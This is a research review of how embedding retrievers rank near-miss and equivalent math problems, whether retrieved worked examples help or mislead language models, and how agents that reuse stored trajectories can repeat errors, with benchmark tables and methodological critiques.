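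The medium version only restates the two conditions, because n ≡ 0 (mod d + 1) means that d + 1 divides n, and a number with exactly two divisors is prime. The number 12 solves the original and all three equivalents. Its divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and adding one to each gives 2, 3 and 4, which divide 12, and 5, 7 and 13, which are prime. The number 6 fails because 3 divides 6, but 3 + 1 = 4 neither divides 6 nor is prime.

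But 6 does solve the near-miss, because the only square that divides 7 is 1, so d is 1 and d + 1 is 2, a prime. The two problems therefore have different solutions, although they start with the same words.

### How the models did

Wen and colleagues used the original problems as queries and had seven embedding models rank a collection of 117,088 originals and variants. At each level, only the equivalent from that level counted as correct. The table shows results for four of the models. Hit@1 is the share of queries for which the correct text ranked first, and Hit@10 is the share for which it ranked in the top ten.

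| Embedding model | Easy: Hit@1 / Hit@10 | Medium: Hit@1 / Hit@10 | Hard: Hit@1 / Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14.8% / 92.1% | 2.9% / 87.2% | 0.01% / 36.9% |
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 11.4% / 96.9% | 2.5% / 91.6% | 0.01% / 53.7% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 6.8% / 86.9% | 1.6% / 81.9% | 0% / 15.6% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 6.8% / 91.1% | 1.3% / 65.5% | 0% / 5.7% |

Averaged over the three levels, the Qwen model ranked the correct equivalent first 5.9% of the time and the Gemini model 4.6%. At the hard level, 0.01% of 15,000 queries is one or two queries. But the best models usually ranked the easy and medium equivalents in the top ten, and the Gemini model ranked even the hard one there about half the time.

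In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Nabira Rashid and Manolis Kellis took a closer look at 500 of these queries, using the Gemini model and a larger Qwen model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. At the easy level, Hit@1 was 12.2% for Gemini and 8.6% for Qwen. At the hard level, Hit@1 was 0.0% for both, while Hit@10 was 55.4% for Gemini and 21.0% for Qwen.

Both models ranked the equivalent in the top ten for more than 95% of queries at the easy level, but at the hard level the Qwen model left it out of the top ten for 79% of queries.

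### What came first instead

The top-ranked text was a near-miss written for the same query in 420 of the 500 queries with the Gemini model and 446 with the Qwen model. In at least 95% of the misses, the top-ranked text also shared more wording with the query than the correct text did.

In one case, the query asks for which positive integers n the inequality

√(x − 1) + √(x − 2) + … + √(x − n) < x

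holds for every real number x ≥ n. The retriever ranked the candidates as follows.

| Rank | Candidate | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near-miss: the same text with > in place of < | 0.860 |
| 2 | Near-miss: a product in place of the sum | 0.840 |
| 3 | Medium equivalent | 0.831 |
| 4 | Easy equivalent (the correct answer in this test) | 0.821 |
| 5 | Near-miss: cube roots in place of square roots | 0.816 |
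| 6–10 | Unrelated problems | 0.75–0.79 |

The flipped sign makes the problem trivial. For any n, x eventually exceeds a sum of n square roots, so no n satisfies the top-ranked version. The original has solutions, such as n = 1.

The retriever separated all five related texts from the unrelated ones but ordered the five incorrectly, and the margins between them were small. Rashid and Kellis found that for 18 of the 500 queries, one copy of a Qwen model ranked the hard equivalent in the top ten while another copy of the same model, running on a different server, did not.

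### How much of the zero comes from the test

The scoring understates how well retrievers do at the hard level. The store always contains the easy, medium and hard equivalents, but only the hard one counts as correct at this level. A retriever could rank all three above every near-miss, as it should, and still get a Hit@1 of 0% because it ranked the easy one first.

Rashid and Kellis report enough detail to correct for this. If any of the three equivalents counts as correct, the Gemini model ranked one first for only 74 of the 500 queries (14.8%) and the Qwen model for only 50 (10%).

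The number of related texts also helps explain why the Gemini model's score at the hard level jumps from 10.0% in the top five to 55.4% in the top ten. A hard equivalent typically competes with two easier equivalents and three near-misses. If all five rank above it, it can rank no higher than sixth.

A second reason for caution is that Gemini 3 Flash wrote the near-misses to resemble the query, and an ordinary store may contain nothing so similar. How often real stores contain such near-misses is an open question, but a collection of textbook exercises could contain many, because each exercise is often a small variation on the last.

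A near-miss may also be useful, since someone who has seen how to handle the version with cube roots may well be able to adapt the method to square roots. MathNet-Retrieve tests for strict equivalence, which is narrower than the structural similarity that makes a past case useful. Wen and colleagues separately had experts pair 35 problems with others that share a method or a lemma, but they used those pairs mainly to study how well models solve problems.

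Finally, language models both wrote and checked the variants, so some supposed equivalents may be flawed. Rashid and Kellis's experiment cannot rule this out because it uses the same variants.

### Household tasks

The second half of *Retrieved but not ranked* applies much the same procedure to agent memory, with no planted near-misses. The store held 336 trajectories from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. Of the 118 queries, 40 came from a benchmark that Kohar and Krishnan released in 2025. Each query was only a task instruction, while each stored text contained an instruction and its trajectory.

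ALFWorld has six task types, such as placing an object, heating and placing it, or examining it under a lamp. A stored trajectory had the right structure if its task type was the same as the query's. To separate structure from wording, Rashid and Kellis then required a correct match to involve a different object and, in a stricter version, also a different receptacle (the place where the object ends up).

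For the instruction "Place a remote control on the sofa", a trajectory that puts a newspaper on a sofa meets the first requirement but not the stricter one. A trajectory that puts a remote control in an armchair meets neither, because both require a different object.

The table compares Hit@1 with the result of picking a trajectory at random. MiniLM is a small, older embedding model.

| What counts as correct | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
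|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of task | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same type, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same type, different object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

Rashid and Kellis conclude from the last row that the retrievers rely so heavily on the names of objects and receptacles that they do worse than random choice at finding the same procedure elsewhere. The first row suggests a milder reading, because three quarters of the Qwen model's first results had the right type of task, and most of those involved the same object as the query. The stricter rules count these same-object results as misses, but an agent that has to move a remote control would probably benefit from a record of moving one before.

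A random pick rarely has the same object as the query, so it rarely loses points this way. A score below chance therefore shows that the retrievers favour familiar objects, but not that they favour the wrong procedure. A more direct test would remove from the store every trajectory that shares the query's object or receptacle, then check whether the first remaining result has the right task type.

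The hit counts are also small. In the last row, the three models had 13, 10 and 8 hits, where chance would give about 17. With 118 queries, random variation of about four hits either way is normal, so the Qwen model's result could easily be luck. Only MiniLM's result is clearly below chance.

When a correct match needed a different object, the Qwen model's Hit@1 was also lower on the 40 benchmark queries, which people had phrased in their own words, than on the other 78, which followed templates (10.0% vs. 21.8%). The two sets had different mixes of tasks, so phrasing may not explain the whole difference.

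### A check on the test itself

Rashid and Kellis also tried a deliberately crude reranker that reordered the first ten results by wording alone. It averaged three measures: the share of words in common, the number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other, and the similarity in length. The reranker uses no information about mathematics or housework, so any effect it has must come from how wording relates to the correct answer in that particular test.

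In mathematics, it made the results worse. At the easy level, Hit@1 fell from 12.2% to about 4.4% for the Gemini model and from 8.6% to about 4.4% for the Qwen model. At the hard level, Hit@1 was already zero.

In the household tasks, the reranker improved the results. When a correct match had to involve a different object, it closed 26% to 36% of the gap between Hit@1 and Hit@10, depending on the embedding model. Rashid and Kellis had expected it to do harm there too.

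The verbs explain most of the difference. Instructions to heat an egg and to heat a potato share the word "heat", which names the step that defines the task. On the 40 benchmark queries, a version of the reranker that compared only verbs produced most of the full reranker's effect, while one that compared the other content words, mainly nouns, produced little. In MathNet-Retrieve, the near-misses keep the query's words and the equivalents change them, so matching on shared wording favors the near-misses.

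Rashid and Kellis therefore suggest running this check on any test of structural retrieval. If reordering by wording hurts, the test's makers have set it up so that similar wording points away from the structural match. If it helps, wording still carries information about structure, and a retriever could do well by matching the right words. The same retriever can score very differently on the two kinds of test, so a score means little unless readers know which kind was used.

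### Design ideas and physics

Evidence from other subjects is more limited. In *StructSim*, Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 12 engineers to compare ideas for products such as a measuring cup for blind people. They saw a source idea and two variants, and chose the variant more like the source. The variants kept or changed the main mechanism, the implementation (the concrete materials and devices) or a supporting part.

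For example, two ideas for washing clothes with less water might share an implementation, tiny bubbles, but use different mechanisms. In one, the bubbles stick to the dirt and float it away, while in the other, ultrasound makes the bubbles vibrate and knock the dirt loose.

In 233 comparisons where most of the engineers agreed on a variant, the embedding methods chose the same one 51% to 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement varied widely around this average, as the table shows for one of the models, text-embedding-3-small.

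| Variant the engineers chose | Other variant | Model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism, different supporting part | Different mechanism, same supporting part | 79% |
| Same mechanism, different implementation | Different mechanism, same implementation | 81% |
| Same mechanism, different implementation | Both different | 94% |
| Same mechanism and implementation | Both different | 60% |
| Same mechanism and supporting part | Same mechanism, different supporting part | 5% |
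| Same mechanism and implementation | Same mechanism, different implementation | 3% |

The first two rows seem to contradict the results from mathematics. When the choice was between a shared mechanism and a shared implementation or supporting part, the embeddings usually matched by mechanism, as the engineers did.

The last two rows cast doubt on this. A model that overlooked small differences would be right about half the time, not 3% or 5%. In these rows, the variant with a changed implementation nearly always scored closer to the source than the variant that kept everything. Perhaps Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the variants, reworded the ones that kept everything more heavily. If so, the variants with a changed implementation may also have won in the second row because their wording was closer to the source, rather than because they shared its mechanism. Each row rests on only 31 to 40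 comparisons, and both embedding models in the study are small or old by current standards.

A small physics test supports the same conclusion as the mathematics evidence. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) describes a set of short statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealised heat engine. Wording strongly influenced which statements were close together in the embeddings. If the embeddings had captured the physics, correct statements would have been close together, as would statements with the same kind of error.

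### Searching without planted near-misses

*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) tested a search closer to ordinary use. A language model reworded 1,000 mathematical problems, changing the variable names, the story and, where possible, the notation. The retrievers then had to match each problem with its reworded version in a pool of about 71,000 documents. Many of the other documents covered related topics or methods, but nobody had written them to mislead.

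| Retriever | Match came first | Match in top 16 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B | 45.4% | 86.9% | 2 |
| Gemini-embedding-001 | 34.1% | 75.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 17.5% | 48.2% | 19 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 12.2% | 37.4% | 48 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 9.0% | 27.5% | 116 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | 8.4% | 21.4% | 436 |

The Gemini model put the match first about three times as often in this test as at the easy level of MathNet-Retrieve. The comparison is loose because the two tests reword problems in different ways and to different degrees, but it suggests that the planted near-misses account for much of the failure on MathNet-Retrieve. They do not account for all of it, since even the best retriever in this test failed to put the match first more than half the time.

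The size of the store also matters. When Georgiev and colleagues limited each search to 150 candidates related to the query, the Gemini model ranked the match first 58.1% of the time.

Training seems to matter more than the number of parameters. ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Embedding-8B are about the same size and belong to the same model family, but ReasonEmbed, which its developers trained specifically on material that requires reasoning, was nearly four times as likely to rank the match first. This fits the idea that embedding models learn to rely on wording because their usual training pairs reward it, although the two models' training may differ in other ways.

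A model can score well on general retrieval tests and still miss these matches. Of the models compared, Microsoft's Harrier-27b has the highest score on MTEB, a widely used collection of such tests. It scored 78.3, while Gemini-embedding-001 scored 67.7. But in the search for reworded problems, Harrier ranked the match first 7.2% of the time. Its median rank for the match was 182, compared with 3 for the Gemini model.

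## Does a superficially similar example mislead the model that reads it?

A superficially similar example sometimes misleads a language model, depending on the model and the task. It does no harm if the model recognises that it doesn't apply. In experiments so far, similar-looking examples have lowered accuracy on some tasks and raised it on others. In one experiment, a deliberately bad example had the same effect as a correct one.

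### Two ways to go wrong

A model can copy steps from an example that doesn't apply, or fail to use an example that does.

*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the risk of copying with two geometry problems. In the target problem, triangle XYZ has a right angle at X, with XY = 60 and XZ = 80. A line from X meets the longest side at a right angle at W, and the problem asks for the length of WZ. An embedding model rated this problem as very similar to one about three right-angled triangles that each have a 60° angle. The shorter leg of such a triangle is half its longest side, so the solution to that problem halves 24 to get 12, then halves 12 to get 6. The target has different angles. Its longest side is 100, and similar triangles give WZ = 80 × 80/100 = 64. A model that copied the halving step would halve 80 and answer 40.

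*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a physics case of the other failure. The example works out how far an unstable particle travels before it decays. It computes the particle's lifetime at rest, multiplies this by a factor γ because fast particles live longer, and multiplies the result by the speed. The new problem needed the same three steps, but the model skipped the second, so its distance was too short by a factor of γ.

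Only copying is a cost of retrieving a surface match. Failing to use a good example limits what even a perfect retriever could achieve.

It can be hard to tell from a wrong answer whether a model copied the example or failed to use its method. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, people choose from 16 chairs in a row so that nobody has a neighbour on both sides. The example lists the adjacent pairs that its own rule forbids. The model should have ruled out three occupied chairs in a row, but it ruled out any two. With eight people, that leaves 9 possible sets of chairs instead of 2,907. Wang and colleagues count this as a failure to use the example's method of listing forbidden patterns, but it could equally be copying, because the example did forbid pairs.

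Their main illustration of copying is also doubtful. The target is about numbers made from the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. The model concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18, as in the example. This is correct, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a mistake. The eight digits add up to 36, and divisibility by 11 requires the two sums to be equal or to differ by a multiple of 11. Since the total is even, the difference must be even, so it can only be 0 or 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10. Any real error must be elsewhere, perhaps in ignoring that the last digit has to be even.

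### Worked solutions that lowered accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Three were Qwen3 models, and two were smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. All date from 2025, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. The test questions came from AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a US mathematics contest, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

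For each question, an embedding retriever searched 114,000 solved problems for the most similar ones. The researchers added these to the model's input, along with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning. Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, AIME and GPQA. One example lowered it by roughly 6% to 16% on AIME and 1% to 5% on GPQA. Three examples lowered it by up to 35% on AIME and by 4% to 8% on GPQA.

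This shows that retrieved worked solutions can do harm, but it doesn't show that their similarity to the question caused the harm. The comparison was with no example, and unrelated examples of the same length might have done as much harm.

The length of the examples could matter a great deal. The reasoning in an AIME example averaged about 6,100 tokens and its final answer another 750, so three examples would fill more than 20,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues allowed a context of up to 32,000 tokens. If that limit covered both input and output, the model had only about 12,000 tokens left for its own reasoning and may have run out of space on hard problems. The GPQA examples were about half as long and did less harm, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

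### When similar examples help

Similar examples work well for many simpler tasks. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (Kweon, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested six Llama and Qwen2.5 models with up to 8 billion parameters on six sets of questions about general knowledge, science, medicine, law and how sentences relate to each other. Examples with the closest embeddings led to better results than no examples in all 36 combinations of model and question set, and better results than random examples in 35.

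Similar examples helped much more on some tasks than on others. When Llama-3.1-8B had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, it got 44% right with no examples, 46% with random ones and 66% with similar ones. On science questions, where it already scored 92%, similar examples added one percentage point.

Chung and colleagues compared similar and dissimilar examples. They tested Llama 3.1, two Qwen2.5 models and two Qwen3 models, all from 2024 and 2025. For each test question, an embedding model ranked all the training questions by similarity. The researchers then gave the language model either the most similar or the most dissimilar questions, up to 128 at a time, each with its solution. They also tried the original set, which they had not selected by similarity.

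| Task | Did the most similar examples help? |
|---|---|
| Sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories | Yes, they consistently beat the most dissimilar ones |
| Geometry | No, they did worse than the alternatives |
| Number theory | No, they did worse than the alternatives |
| Questions about detective novels | No, they did worse than the alternatives |

The researchers attribute the split to what similarity predicts in each task. Two similar questions to a bank usually belong to the same category, so the label of one is a good guess for the other. Two similar geometry problems may need different methods, as the triangle problems did. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) makes small changes to mathematical problems so that the original method fails. For example, a larger number can make it impractical to check every case, or a changed condition can remove a symmetry that the original solution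 relied on.

Mismatched methods may not fully explain the difference between the similar and dissimilar sets. The most similar examples probably also resemble each other, so a set of them may cover fewer methods. The order of the examples could also account for some of the difference, because each set had its own order. In a separate geometry test, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% with 16 examples in an order that moved smoothly from one to the next, and 72.7% with the same examples in an order with abrupt turns.

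### How much do models copy?

If models relied heavily on the steps in an example, wrong steps should do a lot of harm. Chung and colleagues tested this on geometry problems by replacing every worked solution with the one from the first example. They left the questions and final answers unchanged, so nearly all the solutions now belonged to a different problem.

| Model and solutions shown | 16 examples | 128 examples |
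|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correct solutions | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, mismatched solutions | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, correct solutions | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, mismatched solutions | 67.0% | 70.6% |

Chung and colleagues take the small drops at 128 examples, 1.3 and 2.5 points, as evidence that the models learn procedures from the solutions. But the smaller model improved by about 8 points between 16 and 128 examples even when the solutions were mismatched, so most of its gain came from something other than learning those procedures.

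Examples may help partly by showing the model the expected form of an answer. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) gave models eight examples of easy logic problems. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.0% with no examples, 79.7% with eight intact ones, and 80.1% with all eight perturbed. Qwen3.5-2B, a newer but smaller model, showed the same pattern.

Copying does more damage when all the examples use one method and the question needs another. *Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (2026) gave small models 16 examples built from a single sentence template, then tested them on templates that invert its spatial logic. Accuracy fell from 7.35% with no examples to 3.75%. The models were nearly always wrong anyway, so the drop is weak evidence about capable ones. In other experiments in the paper, examples raised accuracy, mainly because the models began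 to answer in the required format.

*In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing a typical surface match. Each question came with ten worked examples from the same scientific domain, but the examples covered related tasks that needed other formulas. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 77.5% in one domain and by 2 to 4 points in two others. It hardly changed in a fourth and rose from 55.3% to 66.9% in the fifth. Examples that match the topic but use a different formula can therefore lower accuracy substantially, but they don't always do so.

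### An expert's choice against a retriever's

MathNet-RAG is a small test made up of the 35 pairs of problems from Wen and colleagues' olympiad collection that experts matched by method or lemma. It compares retrieved examples with ones that experts chose. In one pair, the target problem asks for a proof that a product of 2,014 consecutive whole numbers can't equal a product of 4,028 consecutive whole numbers. In its partner, one person multiplies a billion consecutive numbers and another multiplies two million.

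Wen and colleagues gave seven models the target alone, the target with a problem that Gemini-embedding-001 retrieved, or the target with a problem the expert chose. Both kinds of example came with an official solution. The table shows the scores from human graders.

| Model and release date | No example | Retrieved example | Expert's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (December 2025) | 84.8% | 89.5% | 97.3% |
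| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 46.8% | 55.5% | 52.4% |
| OLMo-3-Think (November 2025) | 45.2% | 54.6% | 47.6% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast (November 2025) | 75.4% | 83.8% | 83.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (November 2025) | 89.1% | 92.9% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 76.8% | 75.2% | 86.6% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (April 2025) | 15.1% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Average | 61.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

On average, the retrieved examples and the expert's were almost equally useful, and four of the seven models did better with the retrieved one. DeepSeek and GPT-5 did best with the expert's example, which was the expected result. Only GPT-5 and Phi-4 scored lower with a retrieved example than with none, and by less than two points.

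Each of the 35 problems is worth almost three points, and the standard errors run from 2.7 to 8.4 points. Even DeepSeek's 12.5-point gain is slightly less than twice its standard error if we treat the two scores as independent. Every model attempted the same problems in all three conditions, so comparing the results problem by problem could be more precise.

The results also depend on who grades the answers. When four language models replaced the human graders, the average was 62.2% with no example, 60.5% with a retrieved one and 65.4% with the expert's. Five of the seven models now scored lower with a retrieved example than with none. Wen and colleagues conclude that embedding retrieval sometimes adds noise instead of useful guidance, but the evidence comes mostly from the automatic grades, which could differ sharply from the human ones. Without an example, Gemini-3-Pro scored 89.1% from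 the human graders and 53.5% from GPT-4o.

### When a good example and a bad one have the same effect

In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis ran a larger test than Wen and colleagues and added a deliberately bad example. DeepSeek-v4-flash, a 2026 model, attempted 210 problems from the same collection in three conditions. It received no example, a problem with similar wording but unrelated structure, or a mathematically equivalent problem with its solution.

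Accuracy was between 67% and 70% in every condition. Without an example, the model solved 146 problems and failed 64. The table shows what changed when it had an example.

| Example | Newly solved | Newly failed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent problem with solution | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Similar wording, unrelated structure | 8 | 11 | −3 |

Changes this small could easily be chance. The more surprising result is that the solution to an equivalent problem didn't help.

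Rashid and Kellis traced this to the limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, which the model hit on about 31% of problems. On the 127 problems it finished in all three conditions, it was right 97.6% to 100% of the time, so no example could improve its accuracy much. The overall accuracy mostly reflected how often it finished. The fame of the competitions doesn't seem to explain the high scores, because the model did about as well on finished problems from lesser-known ones.

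This explains why the bad example did so little harm, but only partly explains why the good one didn't help. Most of the 64 failures were unfinished answers, so the solution to an equivalent problem should have offered a shortcut. With that solution in its input, the model still failed 54 of the 64. It may have worked through each problem from scratch, which would be the second kind of failure, not using an example that applies.

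An earlier pilot shows how a length limit can make examples look harmful. The model ran out of space on 50% to 53% of problems with extra text in its input and on 38.6% without it. Rashid and Kellis discarded the pilot for this reason. The same effect may have inflated the losses that Wang and colleagues measured with much longer examples.

### What decides the harm

How much a poor example matters seems to depend on how much room the model has to improve, how capable it is, and whether it checks that the example fits.

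A model that already solves a problem has little to gain from an example but can still be misled by one. In the scientific tests, adding examples lowered accuracy by almost 11 points in the domain where it had been highest and raised it by almost 12 where it had been lowest. This is only a tendency, since accuracy in another domain started at 85.0% and barely changed. DeepSeek-v4-flash also started with near-perfect accuracy on problems it could finish, yet a bad example hardly affected it.

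A model's capability affects what it can learn from an example. Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.6% in geometry when Chung and colleagues gave it 16 official solutions, but 35.6% when they gave it its own solutions, even though they had selected ones with wrong answers. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the gap was under 3 points. Chung and colleagues suggest that a weaker model learns more from reasoning it can follow than from a correct solution in an unfamiliar style.

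Even with 70 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 sometimes got worse at mathematics as it received more worked examples, while the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 kept improving. Newer models can also learn a lot from relevant examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra predicted positions in a network with more than 80% accuracy when given 32 examples, without writing out any reasoning. This result doesn't show how well the model would ignore unsuitable examples.

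Reasoning models are not immune either, since all five in Wang and colleagues' study did worse with retrieved examples. Their remedy, called Insight-to-Solve, makes the model compare the two problems before it uses the solution:

1. The model lists the similarities and differences between the example and the new problem, without solving either.
2. It reads the example's solution and picks out the techniques that should carry over.
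3. It solves the new problem with those techniques as guidance, but without the example's solution in its input.

In an extended version, the model then looks for errors in its reasoning and revises it. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, averaged over five runs. Self-Refine, a standard method, has a model criticise and revise its own answer without any example.

| Model | No example | Self-Refine | Insight-to-Solve | Extended version |
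|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 34.7% | 41.3% | 42.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 45.3% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 56.7% | 54.0% | 60.0% |

Gains on GPQA were smaller, at 3.4 to 3.9 points for the extended version. GPT-4.1, an older model without built-in reasoning, rose from 34% to 48% on AIME with the basic version.

So retrieved examples can be harmless, and may help, when the model first works out what applies to the new problem. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the examples, because the method also gives the model several more chances to think about the problem. Self-Refine alone beat the basic version for the largest of the three models. Generating 32 answers with no example and taking the most common one did slightly better on AIME than the extended version for all three models.

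Wang and colleagues tried a simpler fix. They let the model write its reasoning with the example in view, then removed the example before the model gave its final answer. This worked better than leaving the example in place but worse than having no example, so some of the harm probably occurred while the model was reasoning.

To check an example, a model also needs something to compare it with. It can test a borrowed method by working through the mathematics, but it can't test an unfamiliar fact, such as the false publisher that misled GPT-4o in Fayyaz and colleagues' tests, in the same way. An agent that follows a past run may not discover that a step doesn't fit until it has taken it.

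## What goes wrong when agents reuse their own past runs?

Developers store records of agents' past runs because these often help a great deal with new tasks, but they can also mislead an agent.

### What agents gain from past runs

Tasks in the same environment share many steps, which an agent without memory has to work out every time. *Memp* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to heat an egg. The agent learns from a stored run roughly where to find eggs and which steps heating involves, which saves it nine steps.

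Giving GPT-4o both full past trajectories and a short script of the general procedure raised its success rate on test tasks in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, from 42.1% to 77.9% and cut the average number of steps from 23.8 to 15.0. With memory, the agent's trip plans scored higher on common sense (79.9 against 71.9 without it) but met the user's hard requirements, such as the budget, less often (9.8 against 12.9).

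A smaller model can gain even more. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model up to four past trajectories per task, without training it to use them. Its success rate rose from 4.5% to 64.2% on ALFWorld and from 10.4% to 35.2% on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. The trajectories came from a scripted expert, so they were probably better than the model's own.

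Most of this gain depended on having records of the same type of task. On the harder types of ALFWorld task, the model never succeeded without memory. It succeeded 65.0% of the time when its memory held records of every type, but only 7.1% when it held records of just the easier types. So most of the useful records resembled the new task in both surface and structure.

### How closely do agents follow old runs?

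When a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this "experience following". They studied three agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, one predicts the path a car should take, and one identifies attacks from network traffic.

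For the health records agent, the researchers measured input similarity as the cosine similarity between the new question and the closest retrieved one. They measured output similarity by comparing the new program with the stored one, using a code plagiarism detector. As the memory filled up, the running averages of both measures rose together. The researchers call the correlation strong but show it in graphs and give no coefficient.

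The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying. Similar questions often have similar correct answers, so two programs may match even if the agent ignored the old one. Two running averages that both rise as a memory grows can also correlate more strongly than the results for individual tasks do. For the driving agent, the paper's appendix defines output similarity as how close the predicted path is to the correct one, which would measure accuracy instead of copying.

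A second experiment is more convincing. Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records as before but replaced the stored paths with correct ones, and its performance improved immediately. Since only the stored paths had changed, they must have influenced what the agent did.

### Errors that spread and records that don't help

An agent that follows its past runs also repeats their mistakes. Suppose the health records agent once wrote a program that counted hospital visits when it was asked to count patients. The agent retrieves that program for a later question about patients and repeats the mistake, and the system stores a second faulty program. The agent can then retrieve two bad examples for the next similar question.

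Xiong and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing which finished runs the system stored. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

| Which runs the system added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the initial records only) | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model judged to be good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
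| Those that agreed with the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run was worse than storing none, and the difference was clear for two of the three agents. Storing only correct runs worked best, but the researchers could do this because they had the answers. Having a language model judge which runs to store is more realistic, but for driving it did worse than storing none.

The other problem is a record that resembles many new tasks but is a poor guide to them. Xiong and colleagues noticed that some records had high input similarity but low output similarity, which they call misaligned experience replay. They suggest that such a record offers little guidance, so the agent has to rely more on its own reasoning. This is a milder failure than copying a wrong method, because the record mainly takes the place of a more useful record.

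Their remedy is to delete a record once the agent has retrieved it at least five times with poor results on average, which doesn't require anyone to understand why the record is a poor guide. When the system judged results by the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% for health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% for network attacks, with little change for driving. When a language model judged the results instead, deletion lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, perhaps because it removed good records. Even with a reliable judge, the agent has to do badly several times before the system deletes a bad record.

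### A procedure for the opposite task

A single bad match can do much more damage when a record contains steps the agent can carry out directly. *STRATA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case on ScienceWorld involving Hermes, an open-source agent framework with a built-in memory.

1. The task is to find a living thing. An agent with no memory solves it.
2. Hermes searches its memory and retrieves a procedure for a task that looks similar but has the opposite goal, presumably finding something that isn't alive.
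3. The procedure lists concrete steps, and the agent carries them out exactly as written.
4. The agent ends up in a state that the simulation penalises. On this family of tasks, Hermes scored −100 with the smaller of two DeepSeek models and −80 with the larger.

Across all the ScienceWorld tasks, Hermes averaged 48.3 with the smaller model, compared with 75.7 for the agent without memory. Zhu and colleagues take this as direct evidence that agents misuse what they recall. However, Hermes may differ from the other agent in more than its memory, so memory may not explain the whole gap. Another system in the same comparison, which retrieved summaries of past runs by embedding similarity alone, averaged 80.4. Retrieving by similarity therefore doesn't always make an agent perform worse than it would without memory.

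### Marking procedures that are easy to confuse

STRATA, the memory system that Zhu and colleagues built, has two defences against this kind of mistake. The first is its similarity score, which is based 65% on embeddings, 5% on shared words and 30% on tags that name the application, the operation and the object.

"Heat tin until it melts" and "cool tin until it solidifies" have very similar embeddings. If the first is tagged "heat" and "tin" and the second "cool" and "tin", they share one of three distinct tags, so the tags add 0.10 to the score instead of the full 0.30. This lowers the record's rank, but the search may still return it.

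The second defence is a contrast link between two stored procedures that an agent could easily confuse. A rule adds the link whenever their operations are opposites on a supplied list, such as heat and cool or create and delete. If a search returns one procedure, the system also adds the other to the model's input, with a warning not to confuse them. The procedures don't have to involve the same object, because instructions for melting lead could also mislead an agent that has to freeze tin.

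The researchers ran STRATA without these links, with links they placed by hand, and with links from the rule. The larger DeepSeek model scored as follows.

| Test | No links | Links placed by hand | Links from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 78.7 | 89.8 | 96.7 |
| ALFWorld | 89.5 | 95.4 | 98.6 |
| WebArena (tasks on simulated websites) | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.6 |

The links helped most in the two simulations where opposite operations are common. They made little difference on web tasks, which contain few such operations. This suggests that the warnings work for the intended reason.

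The size of the ScienceWorld gain is less certain, because the test has only 23 tasks. One task that goes from −100 to 100 raises the average by 200/23, or 8.7 points, so two such tasks could account for nearly all of the 18-point gain.

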